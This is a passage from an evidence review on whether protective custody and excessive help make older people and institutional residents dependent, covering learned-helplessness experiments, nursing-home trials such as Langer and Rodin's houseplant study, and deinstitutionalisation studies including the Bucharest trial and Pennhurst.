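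Helplessness also depends on how much work a task takes. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), rats previously given inescapable shock were worse at escaping later shock when they had to press a bar three times, but not when fewer presses were enough. If people are similar, a discouraged ward might still pick up a spoon but give up on a task with many steps, such as dressing.

### Students and loud noise

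Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, adapted the dog experiments for 96 psychology students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. Some students could stop the tone by pressing a button, some had a button that didn't work, and some skipped this stage. Everyone then had 18 trials in which they could stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side, which alternated from trial to trial. Students whose button had not worked failed to stop the tone on over half of the trials. Those whose button had worked failed on 13 per cent, and those who had skipped the first stage failed on 11 per cent.

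Hiroto's experiment isolates control less well than the dog experiment because he did not match the amount of noise the two groups heard. Students with a useless button heard five seconds per trial, or 150 seconds over 30 trials, while those with a working button heard an average of 1.4 seconds per trial, or about 42 seconds in total. Both groups rated the tone as about equally unpleasant, which is weak evidence against the idea that extra stress caused the difference. Hiroto had also told everyone with a button that they could do something to stop the tone. This was false for one group, and a student who believed it could reasonably conclude that he was bad at this sort of puzzle.

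Another part of the experiment is closer to guardianship. Before the trials with the knob, Hiroto told half of the students that stopping the tone depended on their own skill. He told the rest that they were guessing and that the solution "is really up to me". The knob worked the same way for everyone. Students who thought the experimenter was in charge responded more slowly, and they moved the knob before the tone began on only about three of the 18 trials, compared with about six for the others, but they failed to stop the tone no more often. Being told that someone else was in control seems to have made them slower to act without making them helpless.

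Later experiments suggest that people's explanations for failure matter too. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that the effect carried over between quite different tasks. Students who had faced unsolvable problems were worse at stopping a noise, and students who had faced an inescapable noise were worse at anagrams. But in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed people did much better when they blamed their failures on the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. The paper concludes that failure harms later performance when it lowers people's belief in their own competence.

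Protective custody could be worse than other ways of losing control because a court order or care plan may describe the ward as incapable. A hotel guest also stops cooking her own dinner, but nobody has told her that she is unable to cook.

### The 2016 revision

In *Learned helplessness at fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that their original theory "got it backward". They now think that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that an animal can overcome it by learning that it has control. On this view, the escape dogs had learned in the hammock that they could control the shocks, while the yoked dogs' passivity was an unlearned reaction to a long series of them.

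The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which rats can turn a wheel to stop shocks to the tail. According to Baratta and colleagues, prolonged shock strongly activates cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. These cells release serotonin in other parts of the brain, which increases fear and inhibits escape. When turning the wheel stops the shock, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the activity of the brainstem cells.

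Two experiments tested this. In one, researchers inactivated the prefrontal region while rats had control over the shocks. The rats turned the wheel as well as ever, but they were later as passive as rats that had had no control. In the other, researchers activated the same region in rats whose wheel did nothing, and these rats later escaped well. The rats' later behavior therefore depended on whether the prefrontal region was active, rather than on whether they had had control. The original theory can't easily explain the second result, because those rats had every opportunity to learn that their actions were useless.

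The older account is still used, particularly for people. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* treats the lack of connection between action and outcome, rather than exposure to stress, as the central cause. Results from female rats complicate the newer account. Having control did not protect them, though they learned to turn the wheel as well as the males did. They seemed to learn it as a habit, through a different brain circuit. When researchers shifted them to the circuit that tracks the results of actions, control protected them too. Baratta and colleagues say it is unknown whether anything similar happens in people.

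If the revision is right, a guardian can make a ward passive without teaching him that his efforts are useless. For example, a man might enter a care home after his wife dies, grieving and with a painful hip, while his children kindly take over the sale of the house, his bank account and his appointments. He hasn't learned that his efforts fail, because he hasn't made any. But several bad things have happened to him in a row, and he has had no part in dealing with them, so he has missed the experience that might have countered his passivity. His children may then take his passivity as evidence that they were right to take over.

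The revision also limits this argument, because the default passivity is a response to harm. A ward who is comfortable and reasonably happy has no harm to respond to, so losing control shouldn't make her passive in this way, though she may have difficulty later. Rats that had control over shocks in adolescence were still protected as adults, 56 days afterwards, but activating the prefrontal region without any shock gave no protection. Baratta and colleagues infer that someone who experiences only positive events may not become resistant to adversity. Extending this from rats to people is speculative, but it suggests that a guardian who removes every difficulty could leave the ward content for years and badly prepared for the guardian's death.

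### Benefits that arrive whatever one does

Most protective custody is meant to be pleasant, or at least harmless. Meals arrive, rooms get cleaned, and bills get paid whether or not the ward does anything. Experiments on free food therefore test the comparison with custody better than experiments on shocks do. They also help distinguish the two theories. Maier and Seligman originally predicted that uncontrollable food would interfere with later learning to obtain food, much as uncontrollable shock interferes with learning to escape. The revised theory gives no obvious reason to expect this.

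Experiments on whether free food impairs later learning have produced inconsistent results. Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test*, summarises earlier experiments in which pigeons or rats first got food regardless of what they did. Engberg and colleagues reported in 1972 that such pigeons were slower to learn to peck for food, and asked whether this was "learned laziness". Welker (1976), in *Acquisition of a free-operant-appetitive response in pigeons*, found an effect that lasted only a few trials. Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck found that earlier experience made very little difference to learning. They attributed the differences they did see to competition between old and new responses, not laziness. In several rat experiments, free food even improved later performance.

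Job suspected that the answer depended on what researchers measured. He gave 40 rats different experiences with food and then trained them to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze. He tested them without knowing which experience each rat had had.

| Earlier experience | Average trials needed to learn the rule |
|---|---|
| Earned each pellet by pressing a bar | 41.2 |
| No food in the apparatus | 52.9 |
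| All the pellets at once, at the start of each session | 58.6 |
| Pellets whenever a partner earned one | 65.2 |

The rats that had received pellets on a partner's schedule learned significantly more slowly than both the rats that had earned them and the rats that had no food in the apparatus. But they ran through the maze just as fast as the others, which suggests that free food had not made them lazy. It seems more likely that they were slower to notice that their actions made a difference.

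The evidence is weaker for the rats that got all their pellets at once, which are the most like residents who find dinner on the table. They did not differ significantly from the rats on a partner's schedule. Job suggests that free food given all at once is uncontrollable too, so these rats had received a milder form of the same treatment. That may be true, but a small experiment would also find no significant difference if the effect were weak or absent. Job had also reduced the rats' weight by about 20 per cent beforehand, so the food relieved hunger as well as being a treat, and even these experiments don't quite test what happens when life is comfortable throughout.

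Animals sometimes keep working for food when they no longer need to. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, found that pigeons pecked a disk for grain, and rats pressed a lever for pellets, while the same food was freely available beside them. He thought that producing food could be its own reward. Barton and colleagues made a similar guess about nursing home residents who kept washing themselves although staff gave them little encouragement. But Carlson and Riccio (1976), in *Experience with the reinforcer and the preference for earned rather than free*, found that rats had a weaker preference for earned pellets after being given pellets in their home cages or free pellets just before the test.

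Research on people doesn't settle the question. Job points out that experimenters often reward people by telling them they are right, which may please them or relieve them of the fear of being wrong. A study that seems to be about uncontrollable benefits may therefore be partly about uncontrollable criticism.

Free benefits sometimes make animals slower to learn that their actions matter, but this effect is smaller and much less reliable than that of shock. This counts against any simple argument that generous care makes people helpless. Care is more worrying when it is both controlling and unpleasant, or when it comes alongside pain and loss, as it often does in old age.

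### The effect of a subordinate label

*Self-induced dependence* (1978), by the psychologists Ellen Langer and A. Benevento, describes laboratory work in which people first did a task well on their own. Some then received a label that made them subordinate to someone else, and they did worse than before when they went back to the original task.

This experiment is closer to custody in one way, because the participants had already shown they could do the task. A selection effect can't explain why the same people did worse the second time, and a single experiment is too short for a skill to decline from disuse. The label most likely lowered their performance without reducing their competence. If so, a ward might do poorly on a guardian's test simply because she is tested as a ward.

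The finding fits with Hiroto's, since his students also acted less promptly when they believed somebody else was in charge. But Hiroto varied people's beliefs about a task, not their rank, so his result is not a replication. A surprising effect of a single word on performance needs independent replication in large samples, ideally of people under someone's care, before decisions about wards rely much on it.

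### How long the effects last

Learned helplessness in animals usually wears off in two or three days. Baratta and colleagues attribute this to brainstem cells that stay oversensitive for only about that long. This short duration is a poor match for nursing home stays and guardianships, which can last for years.

In a 1967 experiment, Seligman and Maier waited a week and retested the six yoked dogs that had done badly, and five still failed every trial. Unlike the dogs that recovered within 48 hours, which had been left alone until then, these dogs had already spent ten trials in the test box, mostly being shocked without escaping. That early test may have done the lasting damage by adding a failure in the place where the dogs would have to try again. If something similar happens to people, assessing a ward's abilities in her first bad week would be a mistake, because failing the assessment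 might help to make the problem permanent. Six dogs are too few to establish this, but it would be easy to avoid the risk by waiting.

The experiments also don't measure the kind of loss many wards suffer. The dogs, rats and students had to learn something new, such as jumping a barrier or sliding a knob. The woman who can no longer do up her blouse has lost a skill she learned in childhood, perhaps because her fingers have stiffened or because she has forgotten the order of the steps. A few hours without control can make someone stop trying, but that doesn't reproduce the effects of a year without practice. The experiments were too short to test whether an animal that goes long enough without jumping eventually becomes unable to jump.

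## Randomised trials that gave people more or less help

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets more help and who gets less. Researchers in nursing homes can therefore avoid most selection effects, as they would in a laboratory, while studying people who are already wards. But nobody would let them do something as extreme as dressing half the residents of a home for a year to see whether those residents forget how. Instead, researchers have varied help with something trivial, or have encouraged people to do more for themselves and looked for an improvement. Improvements are harder to interpret because they show that an ability was recoverable, but illness could have suppressed it just as easily as custody.

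### Help with a jigsaw puzzle

The closest test of the claim is *Induced disability in nursing home patients* (1982), by the physician Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer, the psychologist who ran the experiment on subordinate labels. They tested 72 residents (mean age 78) on a simple jigsaw puzzle before and after four sessions in which experimenters helped one group with the puzzle, gave another only spoken encouragement, and left the third alone. The helped group got worse at the puzzle, the encouraged group got better, and the group left alone fell in between.

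Lack of practice explains only part of this. Residents who had help placed fewer pieces themselves, so they had less chance to improve. But missing a little practice doesn't normally make people worse at a simple puzzle, so the help probably discouraged them in some way. They may have concluded that the experimenter thought them incapable. Or they may have waited, in the last test, for the help they had received every time before. In that case their competence hadn't changed, and a patient tester might have seen it again within minutes, as Gelein did with Emily.

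A jigsaw is also a poor substitute for washing or dressing. A resident loses nothing by giving up on a puzzle, and she hasn't done the same one every day for seventy years, so her skill at it is probably easier to disturb. But an assistant who dresses a resident every morning takes over 365 times a year, while the experimenters did so in four sessions. The effect on dressing, if there is one, could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect on the puzzle. Avorn and Langer did assign help at random, and they found that it can lower performance in the relevant population. Each group had only about 24 residents, so the result needs replication, preferably with an everyday task and a retest some weeks later.

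### Responsibility for a houseplant

Six years earlier, Langer and the psychologist Judith Rodin had run a less artificial experiment in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) suggested that many residents of institutions were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that the damage might be reversible.

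The home's administrator held a meeting on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, she emphasised the residents' responsibility for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. Those residents had plants too, but the staff watered them and made the decisions. Questionnaires and observations of behaviour later showed that the fourth-floor residents had improved more in alertness, active participation and general well-being.

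The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives happiness scores from a week before the meetings and three weeks after them. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These scores cover only 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51 per cent. The fourth floor also started 0.32 points higher, almost as much as it later gained.

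A more serious difficulty is that Langer and Rodin randomly assigned whole floors, rather than individual residents, to the two treatments. Hall (2024), in *Hotels and houseplants*, explains that this was meant to stop residents from discovering that their neighbours were being treated differently. But he points out that one floor might have had more sunlight, nicer staff or fitter residents. Langer and Rodin had picked two floors with similar residents, which addresses differences in fitness better than differences in sunlight or staff.

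The usual statistical tests assume that each resident was randomised separately, but a single coin toss assigned them all. If the fourth floor was about to have a better month anyway, because a popular nurse had just started there, it still had a 50% chance of getting the responsibility message. The message would then have looked effective even if it did nothing. To rule this out, researchers would need to randomise many floors or many homes.

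It is also unclear which of the two messages mattered. Telling residents that the staff will look after them is different from telling them nothing, and might itself be discouraging, as a similar message seems to have been for Hiroto's students. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes a later trial in an Ohio nursing home. Some residents were told to care for themselves and make their own decisions, and took responsibility for a bird feeder at their window. A second group was told that their happiness was the staff's responsibility, and a third served as a control group. Comparing the first two groups with the control group can distinguish a benefit of responsibility from a harm of dependence, but with 40 residents split among three groups, only a large effect could be distinguished from chance.

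### The deaths on the two floors

Rodin and Langer went back to the Connecticut home after 18 months and published their follow-up in 1977. They thought the benefits had lasted, judging by nurses' ratings and the residents' health, but the study became famous for its death figures. Green (2014), a psychologist who reworked the figures in an email discussion among psychology teachers, counts 7 deaths among the 47 residents who had received the responsibility message (15 per cent) and 13 among the 44 others (30 per cent).

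The original paper gave this difference a z-score of 3.14. A z-score measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would produce on average. If the treatment did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 600 trials. A published correction lowered the z-score to about 1.74, which corresponds to about once in 12 trials. The correction describes the result as "only marginally significant" and recommends a more cautious interpretation. Green ran a more common test on the raw counts and got a similar result. If two of the 13 deaths had happened on the other floor, the count would have been 11 to 9, and the study probably wouldn't be known for this result.

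Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality, because a result that chance would produce once in 12 trials doesn't rule out an effect. On Green's figures, the odds of dying were 2.4 times higher in the comparison group, but with so few deaths, the true ratio could plausibly be anything from slightly below 1, meaning no benefit, to more than 6. Coyne (2014), a clinical psychologist, considers any effect on mortality in such a small study likely to be spurious. That is a reasonable view, particularly since the treatment was only a talk and a houseplant.

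Stuart McKelvie also defended the study in Green's discussion. He had reread both papers and found no serious errors, though he doesn't seem to have known about the correction. He noted that the people rating the residents didn't know which group they were in, and that the deaths had surprised Rodin and Langer. He thought the main open question was whether anyone could replicate the result. The correction has been less influential than the paper. The McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports Coyne's observation that other scholars had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times.

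The finding that residents became more active when they had choices to make is more relevant to the dependency spiral than the deaths, because a death rate doesn't measure competence. If this finding is right, it supports the second link, since people who take part in more activities also get more practice. But it comes from one floor of one home, and alertness and participation don't directly measure the ability to dress or manage money.

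### What happened when the visits stopped

In a 1976 experiment, Richard Schulz tested whether having control over something pleasant helps people in a retirement home. He randomly assigned 40 residents to four groups. Residents in the first group decided when a student would visit and for how long. Those in the second had no say but knew in advance when the student would come. In the third group the student came unannounced, and the fourth had no visits. Residents who could control or predict their visits did better than the others on measures of health and well-being.

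The two successful groups did about equally well, which makes it hard to credit control itself. A resident who knows that a student is coming on Thursday can look forward to it and get her hair done, whether or not she chose the day. Control may have helped mainly because it made the visits predictable. A nursing home could provide that benefit without giving residents more authority, by telling them what will happen and then doing it on time.

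Schulz and Hanusa reported in 1978 that the groups that had gained from the visits declined after the visits ended, while the other groups stayed about the same. Although this resembles a withdrawal test, the residents' decline is easier to explain as disappointment or loneliness than as a loss of skill, because the students hadn't been doing anything for them that they could have done for themselves.

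With ten people in a group, a few illnesses could also account for much of the difference. If the decline was real, trying to undo dependence by giving wards a new source of control for a limited time may harm them. Residents who looked after a plant could keep it when the researchers left, but residents who chose their visiting hours lost their visitor. This might explain why Rodin and Langer found lasting benefits and Schulz and Hanusa did not, although chance and the allocation by floor might also explain it.

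### A trial of protective services

Most of these experiments changed some detail of life in an institution without changing the custody itself. Apart from a trial in Bucharest that moved young children from institutions into foster care, few studies have randomly assigned how much protection people get. The closest equivalent for older people is a trial by the Benjamin Rose Institute, a charity in Cleveland. Weissert (2005) lists it as a randomised study from 1964 to 1966, with 76 people in the treatment group and 88 controls.

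Margaret Blenkner and colleagues reported a trial in 1971 of older people living in the community who had trouble looking after themselves. The treatment group got caseworkers and home aides who specialised in protecting such people, while the control group relied on whatever other help they could find. More people in the treatment group than in the control group entered institutions, and more died.

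Caseworkers may have raised the rate of institutionalisation by noticing more problems, without making anyone less competent. A caseworker who visits an old man every week will notice the unpaid gas bill and the burn on his sleeve, and she knows how to get him a bed in a nursing home. A man in the control group may have the same burn, but perhaps nobody sees it. Whether the extra admissions are good or bad depends on how dangerous it was for people to stay at home. In a dependency spiral, by contrast, the help itself causes the problems that lead to more help. That would also raise admissions, so we can't tell from admissions alone which explanation is right.

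The deaths are harder to explain away, and they led to a dispute about the trial. Berger and Piliavin reanalysed the data in 1976 and argued that the treatment group had been in worse condition from the start, so the service might not have caused the deaths. Randomisation makes such differences unlikely only when the groups are large. If everyone had a 20% risk of dying with or without the service, chance alone would often produce a gap in death rates of six percentage points between groups of 76 and 88, and occasionally one of twelve. But adjusting for differences after seeing the results gives researchers some freedom to choose which differences count, which randomisation is meant to prevent.

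The trial therefore gives no good reason to think that protective services kill people. It is slightly better evidence that they put people in institutions, because there is an obvious way for that to happen. It does not show whether protection made people less able to manage at home than they would otherwise have been, which is the most important step in a spiral.

### A hospital unit designed for independence

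Researchers in Ohio later tested the opposite approach, in which staff try to prevent dependence before it starts. *A randomized trial of care in a hospital medical unit* (1995) reports on 651 patients aged 70 or over admitted to a teaching hospital with acute illnesses. The researchers randomly assigned them to either usual care or a special unit with handrails, uncluttered hallways, and large clocks and calendars. Staff on the unit followed procedures for preventing disability, emphasised independence, planned for each patient's return home, and reviewed treatment to limit harm from medical procedures and drugs.

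The researchers counted how many of five basic activities each patient could perform independently at admission and again at discharge. The activities were bathing, dressing, using the toilet, getting from a bed to a chair, and eating. Twenty-four patients in each group died in the hospital, and the others fared as follows:

| Change by discharge | Special unit (303 survivors) | Usual care (300 survivors) |
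|---|---|---|
| Better or much better | 34% | 24% |
| Unchanged | 50% | 54% |
| Worse or much worse | 16% | 21% |

This trial has perhaps the most encouraging result of any trial of older people's care. It measured ordinary abilities in fairly large groups, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients at admission. The result suggests that usual hospital care left some people less independent than they needed to be. The patients were in the hospital only for a short illness, so any harm from help or bed rest must have happened quickly.

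The special unit also discharged fewer patients to long-term care, 14 per cent compared with 22 per cent. This could be because its patients were more able, or because its staff had planned from the start to send them home. If planning alone explained the difference, more of the unit's patients should have failed at home and entered an institution soon afterwards. But about 10 per cent of the patients who went home from each group entered long-term care over the next three months, so the unit's patients apparently coped at home about as well as the others, at least in the short run.

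The benefit can't be traced to any one part of the unit. A patient who stops taking a sedative may start dressing herself even if the nurses help her as much as before. The handrails, which are a form of help, could matter too. The trial supports the package of changes to hospital care as a whole, which may or may not have included doing less for patients.

### Patients who could already do more

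Results have been much less encouraging among people who already live in nursing homes. *An Experiment in the Rehabilitation of Nursing Home Patients* (Kelman, 1962) describes an attempt to restore the independence of welfare recipients in 15 private nursing homes in New York City. Doctors reviewed more than 2,000 patients. They excluded nearly 60 per cent as already fully independent in walking and self-care, and more than half of the rest as too disabled or too ill to treat. This left 407 people with physical impairments that limited their ability to care for themselves.

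One group received treatment in their nursing homes from a mobile team that included a doctor, therapists, a nurse, a social worker and a psychologist. Kelman's colleagues offered another group a transfer to a rehabilitation hospital. Two other groups received no treatment, one in the same homes and one in four other homes, in case the treatment changed how staff behaved towards everyone else. A separate team, which didn't know who had received treatment, tested the patients' self-care at a hospital before the programme and again a year later.

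Neither treatment made a significant difference. Kelman concluded that these patients had extremely limited potential to improve their self-care. This seems at first to count against the idea that nursing homes suppress abilities, because if staff had made the patients dependent, a year of skilled encouragement should have undone some of the damage.

But Kelman also noticed that many of the patients had performed at or near full independence when the team first tested them at the hospital, even though they looked debilitated and did much less for themselves in the nursing home. They had little potential to improve on the test, mostly because they already had the abilities that the programme was trying to restore. Suppose a woman can complete nine of the ten steps of dressing when a tester asks her to, but completes only three on an ordinary morning. A year of physical therapy can raise her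 test score by one step at most, and it may do nothing about the six steps that she can manage but doesn't.

This makes the study better evidence of excess disability than many successful trials. It also suggests that the programme failed because it aimed to improve competence, when the problem, at least for many of the patients, was performance. Kelman recommended activities that would encourage patients to use the abilities they had, rather than more clinical treatment.

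Some patients were pessimistic about the future and saw no point in becoming more independent, and some believed they had a right to be looked after. Fewer than half of those offered treatment in a rehabilitation hospital accepted it, even after much persuasion. Patients complained less about exercise when it was part of a social activity, and they looked forward to the company of the treatment staff. But they seldom continued the exercises when those staff were away. Company seems to have been a stronger incentive than independence, much as in Baltes's observations of morning care.

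The nursing home staff had mixed incentives too. They wanted patients to eat and use the toilet alone, because that saved work. But a patient who could walk or dress with some help, and wanted to try, took more of their time than one who let staff do the work. Kelman says that most of the homes also depended on payment policies that discouraged independence. These incentives help explain the first link of the loop and why outside experts had so little effect on it.

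Illness also limited patients' progress. By the end of the year 19 per cent had died, and when illness kept others in bed, they lost what they had gained. Kelman also examined 33 treated patients whose self-care had clearly improved, stayed the same or worsened. Those who improved had received less nursing and more therapy than those who got worse, but this doesn't show that nursing made people dependent. The patients who improved had been more independent and less confused at the start, so they probably needed less nursing. Kelman warned that the comparison had no statistical validity.

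### Activity plans in 41 homes

The effects of Kelman's programme depended on the presence of outsiders. Kerse, Peri and colleagues (2008), in *Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls*, tried to get the ordinary staff to do the work instead. Their trial covered 41 New Zealand homes for people with fairly low levels of dependency. They randomly assigned whole homes, so the two groups rarely shared staff, and with 41 homes the result didn't depend on a single coin toss. The homes with the activity programme had 330 residents and the others had 352, with an average age of 84.

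A nurse helped each resident in the activity group choose a goal that mattered to them and involved moving more, then designed a plan of everyday movements. Someone who had trouble getting out of a chair might start by standing up and sitting down five times, twice a day, and do more as her legs got stronger. The plan went on the wall of the resident's room, and the home's own assistants were supposed to supervise it. For the more dependent residents, this took up to 15 minutes twice a day. Residents in the other group received two social visits, so that any benefit of the programme couldn't be explained just by having a nurse to talk to.

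After a year, the programme had made no overall difference to function, quality of life or falls. Residents with normal cognition may have benefited a little. Their average score on a scale of lower-body function fell by 1.1 points over the year in the activity group and 3.0 points in the social group. But that scale relied on residents' own reports, and tests in which a nurse watched them move or balance showed no difference. Kerse and colleagues doubted the benefit was large enough to matter. Residents with impaired cognition did not benefit, and more of those in the activity group had marked depressive symptoms afterwards.

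This result doesn't establish that residents lose nothing when staff take over, because the programme may not have been carried out fully enough to test that. The intervention nurses reported that 44 per cent of residents in the activity group did few or none of their exercises, and their impression was that some homes had taken up the programme enthusiastically while others had not. Kerse and colleagues found that residents who complied more did not improve more, which counts against this explanation. However, the compliance records were poor, as assistants filled in their checklists less than half the time.

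The programme also added exercises to the day without necessarily removing any help. An assistant could still dress a resident before breakfast, even if the resident stood up from her chair five times afterwards. To test the loop, researchers would need to measure how much help each resident got and show that the programme had reduced it. Hanniffy and Kelly's graded prompts would be a more direct way to do that, but researchers would need to try them with far more than three assistants.

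The trial is also weak evidence about safety. Some earlier trials suggested that making frail people more mobile increases their risk of falling. Kerse and colleagues found no increase, but the residents hadn't become much more active. The depressive symptoms are a better reason for caution. A person with dementia who can't remember why she has a plan on her wall may experience it only as a series of demands that she keeps failing to meet. That explanation is speculative, but an absence of falls doesn't show that asking wards to do more is harmless.

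### Reablement at home

Reablement applies a similar idea to people who live at home. In ordinary home care, a worker might come every morning to make breakfast. In reablement, the worker spends several weeks helping the person make it themselves again, perhaps with a lighter kettle or a stool beside the counter, and then stops coming. The equivalent in nursing homes is function-focused care, in which staff help residents do as much of each task as they can instead of doing it for them.

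In a 2016 systematic review, Cochrane, Furlong and colleagues found only two randomised trials of reablement that met their criteria, with 811 participants in total. People who had received reablement functioned slightly better some months later than people who had received ordinary home care, but the reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as very low. These results fit fairly well with the trials in institutions, where the benefits of encouraging independence also tend to be small or uncertain.

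Reablement is particularly useful for studying dependency because the help is supposed to end. After a few weeks, a home care agency has to decide whether the person still needs it. If the agency recorded what the person could do at that point and what it decided, researchers could check whether people who had received more help in the meantime were more likely to keep receiving it.

### From lower performance to more control

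The second link of the loop has some experimental support. What staff say and do can change how much residents attempt, at least for a few weeks, and the jigsaw experiment suggests that help can discourage people from a task they could do before. The evidence for the third link is mainly about performance. Avorn and Langer's helped group did worse on a puzzle, and Kelman's patients did less in their nursing homes than at the hospital. The hospital unit comes closest to showing that ordinary care reduces everyday abilities, but its staff changed too many things at once to show that excessive help was the cause. No trial gave people months of unnecessary help, took it away, and found that they could no longer do something even with patience and a fair chance to try.

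None of these trials measured whether guardians widened their control in response to a decline. The hospital researchers counted discharges to long-term care, and Kerse and colleagues counted permanent moves to a higher level of care, though they combined these with deaths. Neither team tested whether too much help had reduced people's abilities and so led to the decision to move them. Avorn and Langer could have run a simple version of this test by showing their 72 residents' final puzzle attempts to nurses who didn't know which residents had been helped, and asking how much assistance each person needed with washing and dressing.

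## Studies of people moved out of institutions

No trial has withdrawn unnecessary help from people who had received it for years, but court orders and hospital closures have moved many thousands of people out of institutions, often after decades there. If custody had reduced what these people could do, they should have regained some of that ability after leaving, unless the loss had become permanent.

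A very quick recovery would suggest that people had kept the ability all along, as with Emily and her pudding. If they never recover it, the institution may have caused a permanent loss, but illness could also be the cause. What looks like recovery may also be a skill learned for the first time. A man who learns to cook in a group home at fifty may never have known how, in which case the institution kept him from learning the skill but didn't take it away.

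Most people in these studies moved to smaller homes with staff, and moving didn't necessarily give them back any legal right to decide for themselves. The studies therefore mostly compare one kind of protective custody with a less restrictive kind.

### The Bucharest trial

The best-designed study of leaving an institution concerns very young children. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 in the six institutions for young children in Romania's capital, where many of the children had been abandoned. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome, or an abnormally small or large head. They then drew names from a hat to assign half of the remaining 136 children, who were 22 months old on average, to foster families the researchers had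 found and trained. The other half stayed in institutional care. The researchers also recruited 72 children of similar age who had always lived with their own families.

Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, report the results of IQ tests at age 18:

| Group | Average IQ at 18 |
|---|---|
| Assigned to foster care | 73.5 |
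| Assigned to care as usual | 64.7 |
| Never lived in an institution | 94.8 |

The researchers estimated the benefit of foster care at nine points. Only 95 of the original 136 children were still in this comparison, so the true benefit could plausibly be as small as one point or as large as 17. Any difference is still impressive, because the researchers had handed the foster care network over to local authorities when the children were four and a half, and gains from early programmes often fade.

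The comparison may well understate the harm of growing up in an institution, because the researchers didn't interfere with later placements. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* notes that some children in the care-as-usual group later moved to families, while some foster children lost their first placement. Foster care closed less than a third of the gap between the care-as-usual group and children who had never lived in an institution. It isn't clear how much of the remaining gap comes from the children's first two years. Humphreys and colleagues point out that the never-institutionalized children were not a true control group, since the groups may have differed in nutrition and prenatal care.

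The foster children placed earlier tended to have higher IQs at 18, but age at placement accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in their scores. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes a similar pattern in earlier studies of adoption, in which children who left institutions later generally had lower IQs. Age at adoption was not random in those studies, however, and families may have preferred the children who seemed most alert. The age effect in Bucharest is also uncertain, because the study randomly assigned children to foster care but did not randomize their age at placement.

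Researchers are still following the participants. Megan Hare and colleagues analyzed how well the participants managed everyday life as they became adults, as PsyPost reported in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026) assessed their physical health at an average age of 22.6. The tests at 18 therefore remain the main evidence on adult cognition.

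The trial has an important limitation as evidence for the dependency spiral, because a child of 22 months has few abilities to lose. It shows that institutional care can stop abilities from developing, but provides little evidence on whether it can take them away from adults. The harm also seems to have come from neglect rather than from too much help. Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of early caregiving statistically accounted for about half of the benefit.

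### Pennhurst

The adults who left Pennhurst State School and Hospital, a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities, are a better test of recovery. In 1977 a federal judge, Raymond Broderick, ruled that Pennhurst couldn't provide the care the Constitution required, and in March 1978 he ordered that its 1,154 residents move to small homes in the community. On average, they were 39 years old and had lived there for 24 years. Most had severe or profound disabilities, and about half spoke little or not at all.

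*The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* (Conroy and Bradley, 1985) followed the residents who moved and those still waiting to move. Most of the new homes housed three people or fewer, with staff present whenever residents were home, and all the residents went out on weekdays to work, school or a day programme. The researchers measured everyday abilities with a 32-item questionnaire, scored from 0 to 128, based on what staff said about each person.

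They managed to pair 191 people who had moved with people who had not. Each pair was of the same sex and had similar ages, abilities and levels of problem behaviour in 1978. Over the next five years, the movers' average score rose from 54.8 to 66.3, while the stayers' rose from 55.0 to 55.7. The movers were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the stayers in some way that the pairing missed. But the two groups had similar sight, hearing and mobility, and had lived at Pennhurst for about as long, so staff don't seem to have simply picked the easiest people to move.

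The researchers also assessed 92 people on five occasions, twice before they moved and three times afterwards:

| Year | Home | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Pennhurst | 51.4 |
| 1980 | Pennhurst | 51.6 |
| 1982 | Small homes | 59.9 |
| 1983 | Small homes | 65.2 |
| 1984 | Small homes | 65.1 |

Conroy and Bradley recognised that the first jump might only reflect what the new homes expected of people. If so, the residents' performance rose without any change in their competence, as with Kelman's patients, who did more in a hospital test than in their nursing homes. The further rise in 1983 looks more like learning. The timing doesn't show whether the first jump also involved learning, because the researchers assessed people at least six months after each move, which is long enough to relearn some skills.

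A more serious problem is that different staff described the residents before and after the move. An assistant who looks after three people notices more about each of them than an assistant who looks after thirty, and may want the new home to succeed. This could explain much of the first jump, but it explains the second less well because staff in the small homes were already providing the ratings by then. One of the study's case histories also describes a change that a visitor could see. Robert, a former resident who communicated by signing, told a staff member that he needed the bathroom, walked there alone with a cane, and signed "please" and "cookie" when he came back.

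It is harder to say whether people like Robert were recovering old skills or learning new ones. Evidence at the 1977 trial indicated that the average resident had lost skills at Pennhurst, which suggests that some of the gains were recoveries. But by the time of the study, Pennhurst had improved and its residents were no longer getting worse. Nobody had comparable scores from before the residents were admitted, so the study can't show how much of the eleven-point gain was recovery.

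### Other moves by people with intellectual disabilities

Studies of other institutions found results similar to Pennhurst's. Kim, Larson and Lakin (1999), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Deinstitutionalization for People with Intellectual Disabilities*, the forerunner of their 2001 review, covered 38 studies that assessed people before they left an institution, or within a month of leaving, and again at least six months later. Fourteen of these studies compared people who moved with people who stayed. In all but one, the movers did better, though the difference was not always statistically significant. In these comparisons, self-care and household skills improved most consistently, as one would expect if institutional routine had kept residents from cooking and doing laundry.

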